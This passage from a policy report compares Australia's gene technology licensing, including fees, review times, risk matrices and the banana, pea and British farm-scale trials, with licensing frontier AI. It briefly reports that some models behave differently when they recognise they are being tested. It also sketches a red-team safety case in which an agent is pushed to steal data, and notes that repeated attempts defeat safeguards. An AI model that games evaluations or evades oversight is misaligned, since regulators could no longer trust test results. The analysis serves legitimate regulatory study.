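The government also plans to charge fees for the first time. Companies will pay half the cost of assessing a commercial licence application and a quarter for clinical and field trials, while pure research will stay free. Governments had expected to charge when the scheme began, but held off because the industry was immature and they did not want to stifle research. That reasoning would be hard to apply to companies that spend more than a billion dollars a year on developing AI. An AI authority could recover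 its full costs from the start, although relying on fees from a handful of firms would put its independence at risk.

The authority should be able to manage the number of applications, but deciding them quickly would be harder. If five developers each produced four new frontier models a year, it would receive twenty applications, fewer than half the number of licences that Australia's office issued in 2024–25.

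### The 2011 change to clinical trials

Doctors deliver gene therapy in two main ways. They either put a modified virus into the patient's body, where it carries a gene into the cells, or take cells from a patient or donor, modify them in a laboratory and put them into the patient. CAR-T therapy, which turns immune cells against some blood cancers, works the second way. Trials of both kinds needed a licence from the Regulator until 1 September 2011. Since then, giving patients modified cells has not needed a licence, but putting a modified virus directly into the body still does. The distinction makes sense in a law about organisms that spread, because a virus might pass to someone else and a patient's altered immune cells almost certainly will not.

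O'Sullivan and colleagues explain that the reclassified trials still go to a biosafety committee, a research ethics committee and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator. More than 99% of the trial submissions the TGA receives are notifications that it does not review, but it generally does review trials of modified cells, which are in a high-risk class. The reform therefore removed one of two government checks. No established second regulator covers loss of control over an AI system, so an AI authority should be slower to give up its own check.

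O'Sullivan and colleagues say it is "widely accepted" that the reform helped attract trials to Australia. This is plausible, since a sponsor choosing between countries will notice needing one fewer licence, but the evidence is thin. The Regulator's licence figures stop covering cell therapy trials in 2011, so they cannot show a rise in trials, and the reviewers include people who run the scheme and people at a hospital that takes part in gene therapy trials.

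The same review reports that Royal Prince Alfred Hospital in Sydney obtained Australia's first licence for a gene therapy trial that used a particular kind of virus to treat haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. Few hospitals had handled such trials at the time, and the enforceable conditions in the early licences ensured that staff were trained and that standards were similar across the country. Applicants caused some of the delay, because the local branches of foreign drug companies often lacked the technical knowledge to complete an application and had to keep consulting the parent company.

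The reform came eight years after the first licensed trials of modified cells in 2003. Crops took longer. In 2024–25 the Regulator put a herbicide-tolerant canola on the licence-free GMO Register, the first broadacre crop to be listed, after more than twenty years under a commercial licence. Loosening the rules has required a long record with an organism that stays much the same.

### Would approval before release suit AI?

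In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell consider whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. Under approval regulation, the government requires a minimum of experiments on a product and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. Drug approval is the classic case. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly and identify four areas where the fit is weak.

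Licensing AI models is difficult partly because the product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed composition and an approved use, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or give it longer to reason. Each change can alter what the model can do, so the version a regulator approved might no longer exist a few months later.

The harms are also hard to describe in advance. Carpenter and Ezell refer to "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. A drug trial can count heart attacks in two groups of patients, but nobody knows what to count to learn whether an AI model will one day resist correction, or how large the trial would have to be.

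Harm from AI can also spread further than harm from most drugs, whose side effects stay with the person who takes them, usually after weighing the risk with a doctor. A cyberattack with an AI model harms people who never chose to use the model, and it can move from one computer system to the next.

Finally, an approval that binds only an AI model's original developer will miss much of what determines the risk. One company may train the model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a service that runs on a fourth company's computers.

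These are good objections to treating a model like a pill, but gene technology regulators have faced versions of all of them. The organisms they regulate spread naturally. An Australian licence covers a list of dealings, such as importing, breeding, transporting and disposing of an organism, and identifies the people it binds, who can include many others besides the applicant. This is a better starting point for AI than a certificate attached to a product. The gene scheme is less useful for products that change, because the descendants of a purple tomato keep the same trait, and regulators have never had to license a plant that gained new abilities after planting.

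Carpenter and Ezell would keep approval regulation for AI as a possibility while governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and testing improves, since better evaluations would remove some of the obstacles. Their argument seems right about the experimental half of approval regulation, because passing a test is of little use if nobody trusts the test. It is less persuasive about the licensing half, because a government can require permission, and attach conditions to it, before it has a reliable test.

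Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest how to write such conditions. They contrast broad principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities by a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, quickly building up the regulator's own capacity, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. They argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for them.

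Australia's gene law is moving in the opposite direction. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, it has consisted of prescriptive rules that only legislation can change, and the pending reforms would add principles and more flexible tiers. The two paths are compatible because gene technology has had decades to show which detailed rules are unnecessary. Principles do slow licensing, though, because a licensing officer can check a rule in an afternoon, while deciding whether a company's security is adequate takes judgement, argument and more time.

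### The arithmetic of pace

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length, called the time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely software tasks.

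If a review takes *t* months and this pace continues, the frontier grows during the review by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/3.6. A twelve-month review covers 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, which comes to a tenfold increase. Applied to Australia's statutory periods, the formula gives these results:

| Australian decision | Limit in working days | Rough length in months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
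|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained work, or a change to a licence | 90 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Limited release | 150 | 7 | 1.9 | 4 times |
| Limited release with significant risk | 170 | 8 | 2.2 | 5 times |
| Commercial release | 255 | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |

METR found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on its newer and harder tasks, or a little over three days' work. If that figure grew tenfold while a regulator assessed an application, a company that applied today with such a model could get its answer when the best models were able to do 270 hours of work on their own, or nearly seven weeks at forty hours a week.

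The calculation has limits. A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous, and progress on software tasks may not carry over to biology or persuasion. The trend could also slow down or speed up. Australia's review periods are maximums, and the tomato and COVID-19 vaccine reviews both finished sooner. Even so, an AI authority would need to work several times faster than the gene regulator for its decisions to reflect current AI systems. For frontier time horizons to grow by no more than half during a review, the review has to finish in about two months, which is half the limit for contained work.

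### Licensing a model, a developer or a training run

The effect of a delay depends on what the authority licenses. If it licenses each model before release, a slow assessment can still be accurate, because the model does not improve by itself while it waits. People may find better ways to use it, though, so its abilities can still turn out to be greater than the tests showed. But the decision matters less by the time it arrives. The company has lost most of the commercial value of its model, and withholding that model protects the public less if foreign developers have since released much stronger ones. A developer with a new model every four months would also have three applications open at once under a twelve-month review, all assessed by officials whose latest completed case concerned a year-old model.

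Licensing the developer avoids a separate wait for each model, but the approval becomes outdated as models improve. Australia's most secure laboratories generally have to requalify every three years. At METR's pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would double ten times in that period, about a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but an inspector's approval of safeguards for models that could do an hour's work would be little evidence that those safeguards were adequate for models that could do a thousand hours' work. A developer's licence would need renewal at least yearly, or whenever its models passed an agreed level of capability.

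Licensing a training run would give the authority the most time, because officials could do much of their work while the company was still assembling chips and data. But they would have to base their decision on a forecast of what the model could do. A sensible licence would therefore require the developer to stop at set points to test the model, and to continue only if the results stayed within agreed bounds.

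Internal use is the biggest gap in a scheme that copies drug approval. A company can use a new model for its own software and research long before it sells access to the public. During that time an employee or a spy could steal the weights, and the model could cause harm inside the company's own systems. A licence required only at release would not cover these risks. A slow licensing process would make matters worse, because the company would keep building on its newest model in private while the public and independent researchers had access only to one from a year earlier.

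Gene technology law is much stronger here because it starts with containment. A scientist needs permission to make the organism, and the tiers for contained work apply whether or not anyone plans a release. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a licence for internal use. It could set security requirements for the weights, limit who may use the model and for what, and require the developer to report serious failures to the authority. Because the public would not yet have access, the authority could decide on this licence faster than on a release, as Australia's Regulator does for contained work.

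### What tiers, conditions and variations can do

Tiers save time by keeping easy cases away from the regulator. An AI authority could exempt models far below the frontier. It could also let a committee inside the company clear minor updates against a published list, under terms the authority sets. The fifteen-month lag in Australia's low-risk notifications would be much too long for AI, since the frontier would grow about eighteenfold in that time. A company could easily report each clearance to the authority the same day.

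The harder problem is that Australia's lower tiers depend on experience. Officials know which experiments are low-risk because laboratories have done them many times with the same few organisms. Australia had eight years' experience of trials with modified cells when it stopped requiring licences for them. Each frontier model is new, and it would be obsolete before an authority had that much experience of it. Tiers can therefore reduce the number of models that need individual review, but the most capable models will stay in the top tier and still need it.

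Standing conditions are more promising. A regulator can grant a licence quickly and attach continuing duties, as the tomato licence did with audits, reports of unintended effects and a later review. For AI, the useful conditions would depend on what a model turns out to be able to do. A developer might have to pause and notify the authority if a named test showed that a model could help with cyberattacks. Australian inspectors already consider something similar when they choose which field trials to visit, giving weight to milestones such as flowering and harvest. A condition like this keeps pace with the technology because it takes effect when the model reaches a given ability, not on a fixed date. It still requires a decent test, so Carpenter and Ezell's worry about evaluation applies here too. No condition would let the authority recall a model once the developer has published its weights.

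A licence holder can apply for a variation, a change to an existing licence, instead of making a complete new application. In 2024–25 Australia's Regulator approved 43 variations to licences for contained work and release, and issued 44 new licences. But a variation can take up to 90 working days. AI developers update their models far more often than that, and the frontier more than doubles in that time. An AI licence would therefore have to define in advance a range of changes that the developer could make without asking. That range might include additional safety training but exclude a large increase in computing or a new ability to act without supervision.

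A government would also have to decide what happens when the authority misses a deadline. Automatic approval would reward companies for submitting complicated applications late, and automatic refusal would let an underfunded office halt an industry by being slow. Australia's separation of contained work from release suggests a compromise. The developer could keep using the model internally under its existing conditions, but could not release it until the authority decided. That would be safe only if the conditions on internal use were strict, because a developer with a very capable model may be in no hurry to release it.

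## How regulators assess risks that science cannot yet settle

Regulators reviewing a licence application must judge the risk of harm that may never have happened before. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Analysis Framework 2013* (2013) sets out how Australian officials should do this. It defines risk as the potential for harm from an activity. Assessors ask what could go wrong, how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much concern it deserves.

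### From a worry to a rating

Assessors begin by writing "risk scenarios". A scenario needs a source of harm (some new trait in the organism), a harm to people or the environment, and a plausible chain of events connecting them. For example, pollen might carry a drought-tolerance gene to a weedy relative, which then spreads into a nature reserve and outcompetes native seedlings. Scientists can check each step in that chain. "Modified crops are unnatural" is not a scenario because it includes neither a harm nor a chain of events.

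Risk scenarios are easy to invent. One group of researchers listed almost 200 for a hypothetical herbicide-tolerant canola, but when the Regulator assessed two real herbicide-tolerant canolas, it found only four scenarios that merited detailed study. Assessors drop a scenario if gene technology would not cause the harm, if no plausible and observable pathway leads to the harm, or if a first look suggests the risk is trivial.

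They rate the survivors on two scales. Consequences run from marginal to major. If a modified plant stops fewer than 10% of the desirable plants around it from establishing, for example, the harm is minor, and above 50% it is major. Likelihood runs from highly unlikely to highly likely, and a long chain pulls it down. If a harm needs five independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. A matrix then combines the two ratings:

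| Harm | If highly unlikely | If unlikely | If likely | If highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low |
| Minor | Negligible | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Intermediate | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Major | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |

A negligible risk needs no action. A moderate risk needs countermeasures that have been shown to work, and a high risk is unacceptable unless the countermeasures are both highly feasible and effective. The Regulator writes these measures into the licence as conditions, and prefers preventing harm to repairing it. It is better to break the chain of events leading to harm at two points than at one, so people who transport modified seed must use double containers and have a plan for cleaning up spills. Some precautions create new risks, as when a chainmail glove protects a laboratory worker from needles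 but makes the hand clumsier, so spills become more likely.

Finally, assessors state what they do not know. They distinguish limited evidence, such as small samples, from unclear concepts, such as a disputed definition of damage. They can respond by asking for more data, assuming the worse outcome or adding controls. When they set the distance between a trial and neighbouring crops, for instance, they consider the farthest that pollen travels as well as the average distance.

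The ratings are in words because there is seldom any record of harm to count. Staff admit that words are vague and that two assessors may rate the same scenario differently, but argue that numbers based on poor data would only look more precise. This argument justifies the use of words better than it justifies the matrix. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices can give the same rating to very different risks. Australia's matrix rates both an almost certain minor harm and the highly unlikely loss of an entire species as "moderate". It is good enough for deciding which risks need treatment, but poor for judging which of two moderate risks is worse.

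### A banana that resists Panama disease

The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan for DIR 199* (2024) shows how the method works in practice. Queensland University of Technology applied to commercially release a Cavendish banana plant to which it had added a wild banana's gene for resistance to Panama disease. The disease is caused by a soil fungus that blocks the plant's water supply. One strain, tropical race 4, attacks Cavendish bananas, which make up about 97% of the Australian banana market. Fungicides do not get rid of it, and its spores last for decades in the soil.

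The assessors first set several pathways aside. The new gene was unlikely to reach wild relatives because Cavendish bananas make hardly any viable pollen or seed. If the plant lost its resistance, growers would be in the same position as before. The assessors also set aside unauthorised activities because they are punishable under the Act and the Regulator checks that applicants are suitable. The two remaining scenarios were that the plant poisons people or animals or causes allergies, and that it spreads beyond farms and becomes a weed.

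The first scenario took more work to assess because the gene had not inserted cleanly. The plant's DNA contained three full copies of the inserted material, two fragments, and seven new stretches that could conceivably code for a protein. A computer search for the signals that would switch these stretches on was inconclusive. The university then examined RNA, the working copy a cell makes of an active gene, from leaf, root and ripe fruit, and found no sign that any of the seven was active. Nor did the sequences closely resemble known toxins or allergens. The weed scenario was easier to dismiss because the plant is sterile, needs warmth and plenty of water, and competes badly with other plants. Officials also remove stray banana plants for biosecurity reasons.

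The screening ruled out both scenarios, so the assessors did not need the matrix. They rated the risk as negligible, as they did in the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *DIR 222* (2026), a plan for a trial of a virus that multiplies mainly in cancer cells. In practice, the screening evidently matters more than the matrix.

The banana plan also notes that the resistance gene might protect the plant against other diseases, which could help it survive in the wild. The assessors had no evidence for or against this, but judged the overall uncertainty to be low. The licence has general conditions like the purple tomato's and requires the university to supply a method for detecting the plant. It does not name any particular sign of harm to look for, because the assessors rated no risk above negligible. This is logical, but monitoring is therefore lightest where the assessors are most confident,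 and an error in the screening might take a long time to show up.

### Precaution and the rule against counting benefits

The Gene Technology Act contains a version of the precautionary principle. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The clause does not mention human health, and an official can invoke it only once there is a threat. It does not require the Regulator to refuse a licence whenever something is unknown. Yusoff nevertheless finds precaution throughout the Act's design, especially in the refusal to consider a GMO's usefulness.

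GE Free New Zealand (2023), a campaign group, cited the clause when it opposed the banana for lack of environmental information. Critics of precaution say it leads to arbitrary decisions, delays useful products and lets people object without describing a plausible route to harm. Australia's method is closer to these critics' view, since it gives little weight to a gap in knowledge unless somebody can explain how it might lead to damage. This keeps assessments finite, but it only works for harms that somebody has thought of.

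Scientific uncertainty matters most when nobody can undo a release. Nobody could recall an organism with a gene drive once it had spread through a wild population, so regulators need to assess it far more comprehensively than a sterile banana. How much proof a regulator demands in advance should depend partly on whether it could reverse a mistake.

The Australian Regulator cannot consider benefits when assessing a licence, according to a slide by Thygesen (2023). The university offered its banana as a backup in case Panama disease devastated the industry, but the Regulator could not count that in its favour. One objection is that refusing a licence has risks too, and an assessor who looks only at the harm from approval overlooks them. Defenders can reply that growers and shoppers still decide whether a licensed banana is worth having, and that the rule stops a regulator from accepting a danger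 because the product is exciting.

Excluding benefits from the assessment works well when nearly every application is found to pose negligible risk, because there is then nothing to trade off. It would work much less well for an AI model that helps defenders and attackers find the same software flaws. Even in gene technology, the exclusion is incomplete. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator explains that people might call severe side effects harmful in a cold remedy but not in a cancer drug. The only difference between the two is the benefit, which therefore affects the assessment through the definition of harm.

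### The conventional counterpart

Assessors usually ask whether a GMO is riskier than the organism it came from, rather than whether it is safe in absolute terms, because ordinary bananas already contain allergens and ordinary canola spreads along roadsides. Australia compares the GMO with its parent in the place where it will grow, under normal farming conditions.

The EU has made this comparison more formal. An applicant grows the modified plant at eight or more sites, alongside several commercial varieties and its conventional counterpart, a variety with nearly the same genes apart from the modification. Statisticians test whether the modified plant differs from its counterpart and whether it falls within the normal range of the commercial varieties. If it falls outside that range, scientists have to work out whether the difference matters.

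The second test partly answers a criticism made in *Nature* in 1999. Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer objected that nobody had defined how similar a modified food had to be to count as equivalent, so regulators could use the idea as an excuse to skip toxicology. The test defines the required similarity by the range found among commercial varieties. Since 2013 the EU has also required a 90-day rat feeding study for most modified crops, even when the comparison shows nothing unusual.

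A comparison is also unreliable if its control is poor. In the banana trials, eight of eleven nutrients in the fruit differed significantly between modified and ordinary plants in one harvest, but only manganese did in the next. The researchers had tested fruit from ten plants of each kind, but peel from only two ordinary plants. By then Panama disease had infected many of the ordinary plants, which may explain some of the differences. The assessors noted these problems and relied more on other evidence, such as the origin of the gene.

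Sometimes an organism has no good counterpart to compare it with. The parent may itself be heavily modified, the species may be new to Australia, or the organism may be a synthetic mixture with no clear parent. Assessors then use a general scale of harm and lose most of the help a familiar baseline gives.

### The pea that Australia dropped

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, spent about a decade developing a field pea to resist the pea weevil. The added gene came from the common bean and produced a protein that stops the insect from digesting starch. People have eaten beans for thousands of years, so the protein looked safe.

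Researchers at the Australian National University fed mice seed from the modified pea, the ordinary pea or the bean, and then exposed them to the purified protein. Only the mice that had eaten the modified pea showed an immune reaction, which included inflamed lungs. The protein had almost the same sequence in the modified pea and the bean, but the pea's cells had attached sugars to it slightly differently. CSIRO dropped the pea in 2005, when the results appeared.

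For years CSIRO's modified pea was the standard example of a danger that a comparison on paper would miss. In 2013 a team led from Vienna reported mouse experiments in which the original bean protein provoked reactions as strong as those to the version made in the pea, and even mice that had eaten ordinary peas reacted. On that evidence the modified pea was no more allergenic than its comparators, and CSIRO may have abandoned a harmless crop. The first result still justified stopping, since a pause would disrupt little while no farmer was growing the pea. But a regulator that treats one animal experiment as final can approve a harmful product or reject a safe one, and nobody had much incentive to repeat the test once CSIRO had dropped the pea.

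### Buying evidence in stages

As a developer moves from the laboratory to a field trial to commercial planting, each stage allows a little more exposure and produces data that the previous stage could not. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) describes the problem that stages help to solve. The technology scholar David Collingridge observed that regulation is easy to change while nobody can foresee the need for it, but slow and expensive to change once the need is obvious. Stages extend the period in which change is easy.

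A genetically modified banana had its first field trial under a licence from 2011. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan for DIR 146* (2016) covers the second trial, on up to six hectares of one farm in the Northern Territory. The site had to be behind locked gates and at least a kilometre from the nearest natural waterway. Staff bagged or removed the male flowers and shredded the fruit, and nobody was allowed to eat it. These controls made up for what the assessors did not yet know about ten candidate genes.

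The trials showed that the resistance worked. After several crops, the fungus had infected 87.5% of the ordinary plants and 20% of the modified ones in the first trial, and 66% and 2% in the second. The plans for both trials listed what the Regulator would want to know before a larger release, including how the plants coped with stress and whether they might cause allergies, so the university knew the questions years in advance and answered them in its commercial application. The commercial licence came about thirteen years after the first trial licence.

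Small trials are bad at showing what happens when thousands of farmers use a product in their own way. Britain tried to find this out for herbicide-tolerant crops before it allowed commercial planting. Conservationists feared that the crops would let farmers kill nearly every weed, which would starve the insects and birds that depend on weeds. In 1999 the industry agreed to delay planting while researchers ran the farm-scale evaluations, which reported their main results in October 2003.

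The researchers used about 60 fields each for beet, maize and spring oilseed rape, and split every field in half. The farmer grew a conventional variety with the usual weedkillers on one half, and a variety engineered to tolerate a broad-spectrum herbicide, sprayed with that herbicide, on the other. The researchers chose the number of fields so that they would probably detect about a 1.5-fold difference between the two halves.

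In beet and rape, the modified halves ended the season with one-sixth to one-third as much weed growth and weed seed as the conventional halves, and about 20% fewer weed seeds remained in the soil afterwards. In maize, the modified halves had 82% more weed growth late in the season and 87% more weed seed. The harm or benefit thus came from the weedkiller and the timing of the spraying, and had little to do with the plant's biology, so laboratory tests of the plant could not have predicted it.

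The maize comparison was awkward because most farmers growing the conventional crop used atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. A reanalysis found that the advantage of modified maize would shrink without atrazine but not vanish. In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing the beet and rape and would accept the maize under conditions. Bayer, the maize's developer, gave up on it within weeks, complaining that the conditions would make it uneconomic. Britain had spent several years and millions of pounds on unusually good evidence about crops that nobody went on to grow there. The trials still succeeded as regulation because they replaced a general argument about modified crops with different answers for different crops.

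### How well did the assessments predict?

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about two decades of commercial genetically modified crops, drawing on more than 900 publications. It found no substantiated evidence that eating them was riskier than eating conventional crops. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where people ate far less of them. It found no pattern suggesting that the crops had contributed to cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies.

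National statistics on genetically modified crops are encouraging for the assessors, but they would miss a small or slow effect. Most of the crops had one of two traits, herbicide tolerance or insect resistance, so the long record covers only a few kinds of change. The record also cannot show how many safe products the assessments kept off the market.

The environmental findings were less favorable. The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had damaged the environment, but it called the evolution of resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Where farmers sprayed the same herbicide year after year, weeds that could survive it took over. Insects also evolved resistance to some insecticidal crops, mostly where the plants made too little of the toxin or farmers did not plant large enough refuges, which are plots of ordinary crop that keep susceptible insects alive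 to breed with resistant ones. Regulators had foreseen the insect problem and required refuges. They had much weaker tools for weeds, because no American agency had a clear duty to manage how farmers used herbicide across a whole region.

Assessors handled questions about the organism well and questions about its users less well, as in Britain. An AI authority should expect the same pattern, with a larger share of the questions concerning users.

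### The same steps for a frontier model

In the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Generic risk assessment framework for organisms* (2021), staff proposed using the same chain of source, pathway and harm for every type of organism, not only plants. An AI scenario can follow the same chain. For example, a novice asks a model how to make a pathogen, and the model supplies knowledge the person lacked. The person then obtains materials, grows the pathogen and releases it, and people fall ill.

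An AI evaluation tests what a model can or will do, and it usually covers one link in such a chain. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed its stricter safeguards, so it applied them without waiting for proof. OpenAI made a similar choice for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both decisions were precautionary in much the way the Australian Act describes, except that each company set its own threshold, ran its own test and judged its own result.

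A safety case uses such evidence in a structured, documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people. In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent working inside its developer's own systems. A red team, people who play the attacker, tries to get the agent to steal data. For the case to hold, the red team must have drawn out the model's full ability, the safeguards must work as well in daily use as in the test, and the developer must leave a margin for error.

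In Australia, the applicant supplies data and officials write the risk plan, whereas with a safety case the developer writes the argument and officials look for flaws in it. Safety cases suit a field in which companies know far more than the state, but a company can leave out the scenario it finds hardest to answer. An AI authority could prevent this by publishing a list of scenarios that every safety case must address and adding new ones as they come up.

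Staged deployment is the AI version of the field trial. A developer might start with its own staff, move on to vetted outside testers, then sell access through its servers, and only then consider publishing the weights. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November while watching for misuse, and reported no strong evidence of any. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator ranks an absence of reported problems second from the bottom in its ranking of evidence, just above unsubstantiated statements, so a developer learns little from a stage unless somebody has decided beforehand what to measure. The stages also have to be reversible. A developer can withdraw access through its servers, but published weights, like a released gene drive, are hard to recall.

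### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators can compare a modified banana with an ordinary one, but a frontier model has no agreed counterpart. Anthropic compared people who had its model with people who had only the internet, which is sensible for assessing misuse. A developer could instead compare a new model with its previous one or with those competitors already sell, which is tempting because the difference is nearly always small. But if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, every one can pass while the total risk climbs. An authority should set the baseline itself and keep it unchanged for several years.

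Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem. The banana's assessors could set aside unauthorised activities because criminals would gain little from misusing the plant, but misuse is one of the main scenarios for AI. It also makes long chains of events more likely than they look, because the steps no longer depend on chance alone. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and attempts are independent. Someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, since 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05. A rating of "highly unlikely" is therefore fair for a single attempt but wrong for an attacker who can keep trying.

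Even without attackers, rare failures add up when a model is widely used. If testers run a model 10,000 times and see no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that could still mean up to about 300 failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is the weakness Wang and colleagues identified.

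Evaluations can also show clearly that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it lacks one. The testers may have used poor prompts, given the model too little time or lacked the right tools, and a more skilful user may soon succeed. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in an evaluation is less reassuring than it looks.

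An authority could still use evaluations if it treated dangerous and reassuring results differently. A dangerous result should be enough to trigger conditions at once, as the first mouse experiment was enough to stop work on the pea. A reassuring result should count for much less, at least until testers outside the company have tried to overturn it. For the most severe harms, it would be wiser to base conditions on how bad the outcome could be and leave out the likelihood rating, because nobody can yet estimate the likelihood.

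## How expert advisers are chosen and how capture happens

Testers can check a developer's reassuring results only if they are independent of it, and such people are scarce in any new technology. People who understand a technique well enough to judge it have usually worked on it, and many hope to continue. Regulators and their advisers can drift towards the interests of the companies they oversee, which scholars call capture. Capture can happen without bribery, and the people involved may not notice it.

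The best-known account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a favourable rule is worth a lot to each firm while the cost to each member of the public is too small to fight over. Part of his evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States with many farm lorries tended to allow heavier loads, as did states whose railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from road haulage.

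Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the analysis of drug approval as a model for AI, and the historian David Moss thought scholars were too quick to allege regulatory capture. In their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask an accuser to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's wishes, and that the industry set out to cause that shift. They also distinguish weak capture, in which industry weakens a regulation that still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation.

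### Money, careers and data

Financial ties are the most visible route to capture. An adviser may hold shares in an applicant, consult for it, or run a laboratory on its grants. Career ties are less visible. An official who may want a job in industry has a reason not to make enemies there, and one who came from industry may still see problems the way former colleagues do.

A regulator's dependence on the applicant's own data is harder to remove than a compromised adviser, because the regulator cannot easily repeat every experiment. Monsanto's application to sell MON 863, a maize that resists a root-eating beetle, included a 90-day feeding study in rats, whose full report the company treated as confidential. Greenpeace sought access, and in June 2005 a German court ordered the report's release. French researchers reanalysed the data in 2007 and reported signs of liver and kidney damage. The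 European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed the data again and still thought the differences had no biological significance. Its scientists were probably right, but nobody outside the company and the regulators could check until the court ordered the release.

Seed companies also used contracts to forbid buyers from doing research on their seed without permission. In February 2009, 26 American specialists in maize insects told the Environmental Protection Agency that this kept public scientists from testing the crops independently. They withheld their names because their work depended on the companies' cooperation. The industry soon agreed to let university scientists study seed that was already on sale, but the companies kept control of products awaiting approval.

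### Australia's technical committee

The Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee is the main source of outside scientific advice for Australia's Regulator. The federal minister appoints up to 20 members after consulting the Regulator and the states and territories, most of which must agree. Scientific members need skill or experience in at least one of the fields listed in the Gene Technology Act, such as virology, entomology, clinical medicine, public health or risk assessment. Yusoff notes that the lay member and the member who also sits on the ethics committee need no expertise in gene technology.

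The committee advises the Regulator, who makes the decisions. The committee's published communiqués record what it asked the Regulator to consider, such as whether people might be accidentally exposed to an organism, or whether the applicant should say more about the contents of a vaccine. Readers can compare this advice with the final risk plan. The Gene Technology Regulations set out how committee members must disclose their interests.

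Powles and Yusoff claim that this structure shields the Regulator from lobbying, and they are probably right about individual applications. The Act forbids anyone to direct the Regulator on whether to grant a particular licence, and no one who has worked in the previous two years for a company whose main business is GMOs can be appointed to the post. To influence the banana licence, a lobbyist would have had to persuade a large group of specialists who publish their advice, and then an official who was free to ignore that advice.

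The committee is more exposed to a shared outlook among its members. Many people with the right skills work at universities and public research agencies, which hold many of the Regulator's licences. Disclosure deals with one application at a time, but a plant scientist who gains nothing from a rival's field trial may still want field trials in general to be easy. Campaigners against modified crops have long complained about such advisers.

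The 2016–2019 review of gene editing is a fair test of whether that outlook decides policy, because a lot was at stake and the Regulator had published several options. One would have excluded organisms according to the final change in their DNA, which would have freed many more edited crops from regulation. The Regulator exempted only edits made without a template to guide the DNA repair. A captured regulator would have given the industry more, and CropLife was still complaining in 2026.

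Lobbyists also have easier targets than the committee. Ministers approve changes to the Regulations, and a single exemption can matter more to a company than any one licence. The law protects the Regulator's independence only in decisions on individual licences.

### The European GMO panel

EFSA relies on panels of outside scientists who keep their ordinary jobs. Its GMO panel assesses every application to grow or sell a modified crop, and critics have accused it of capture more often than any other gene technology adviser.

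Suzy Renckens ran the EFSA unit that supported the panel from 2003. In 2008 she left for Syngenta, a Swiss company that sells modified seed, to work on biotechnology regulation. Officials who leave an EU body and take a new job within two years must report it, so that their old employer can forbid the move or attach conditions. EFSA let her take the job without specific restrictions. Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU bodies. In December 2011 the Ombudsman found that EFSA had not followed the procedure properly or examined the possible conflict of interest thoroughly enough. Nobody showed that Renckens had favoured Syngenta while in office, and Carpenter and Moss would want that evidence before calling it capture.

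Testbiotech also objected to the panel's chair, the Dutch food safety scientist Harry Kuiper, who led it for most of its first decade. Kuiper had worked with the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body funded by food, chemical and biotechnology companies. An ILSI group led by a Monsanto scientist had worked on assessing modified crops by comparing them with conventional ones, and EFSA's guidance used a similar comparison. In Testbiotech's view, industry had helped design the test for its own products. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had already recommended such comparisons in 1993, so EFSA might well have adopted the method without Kuiper. Influence is hard to prove when industry and regulators belong to the same scientific community.

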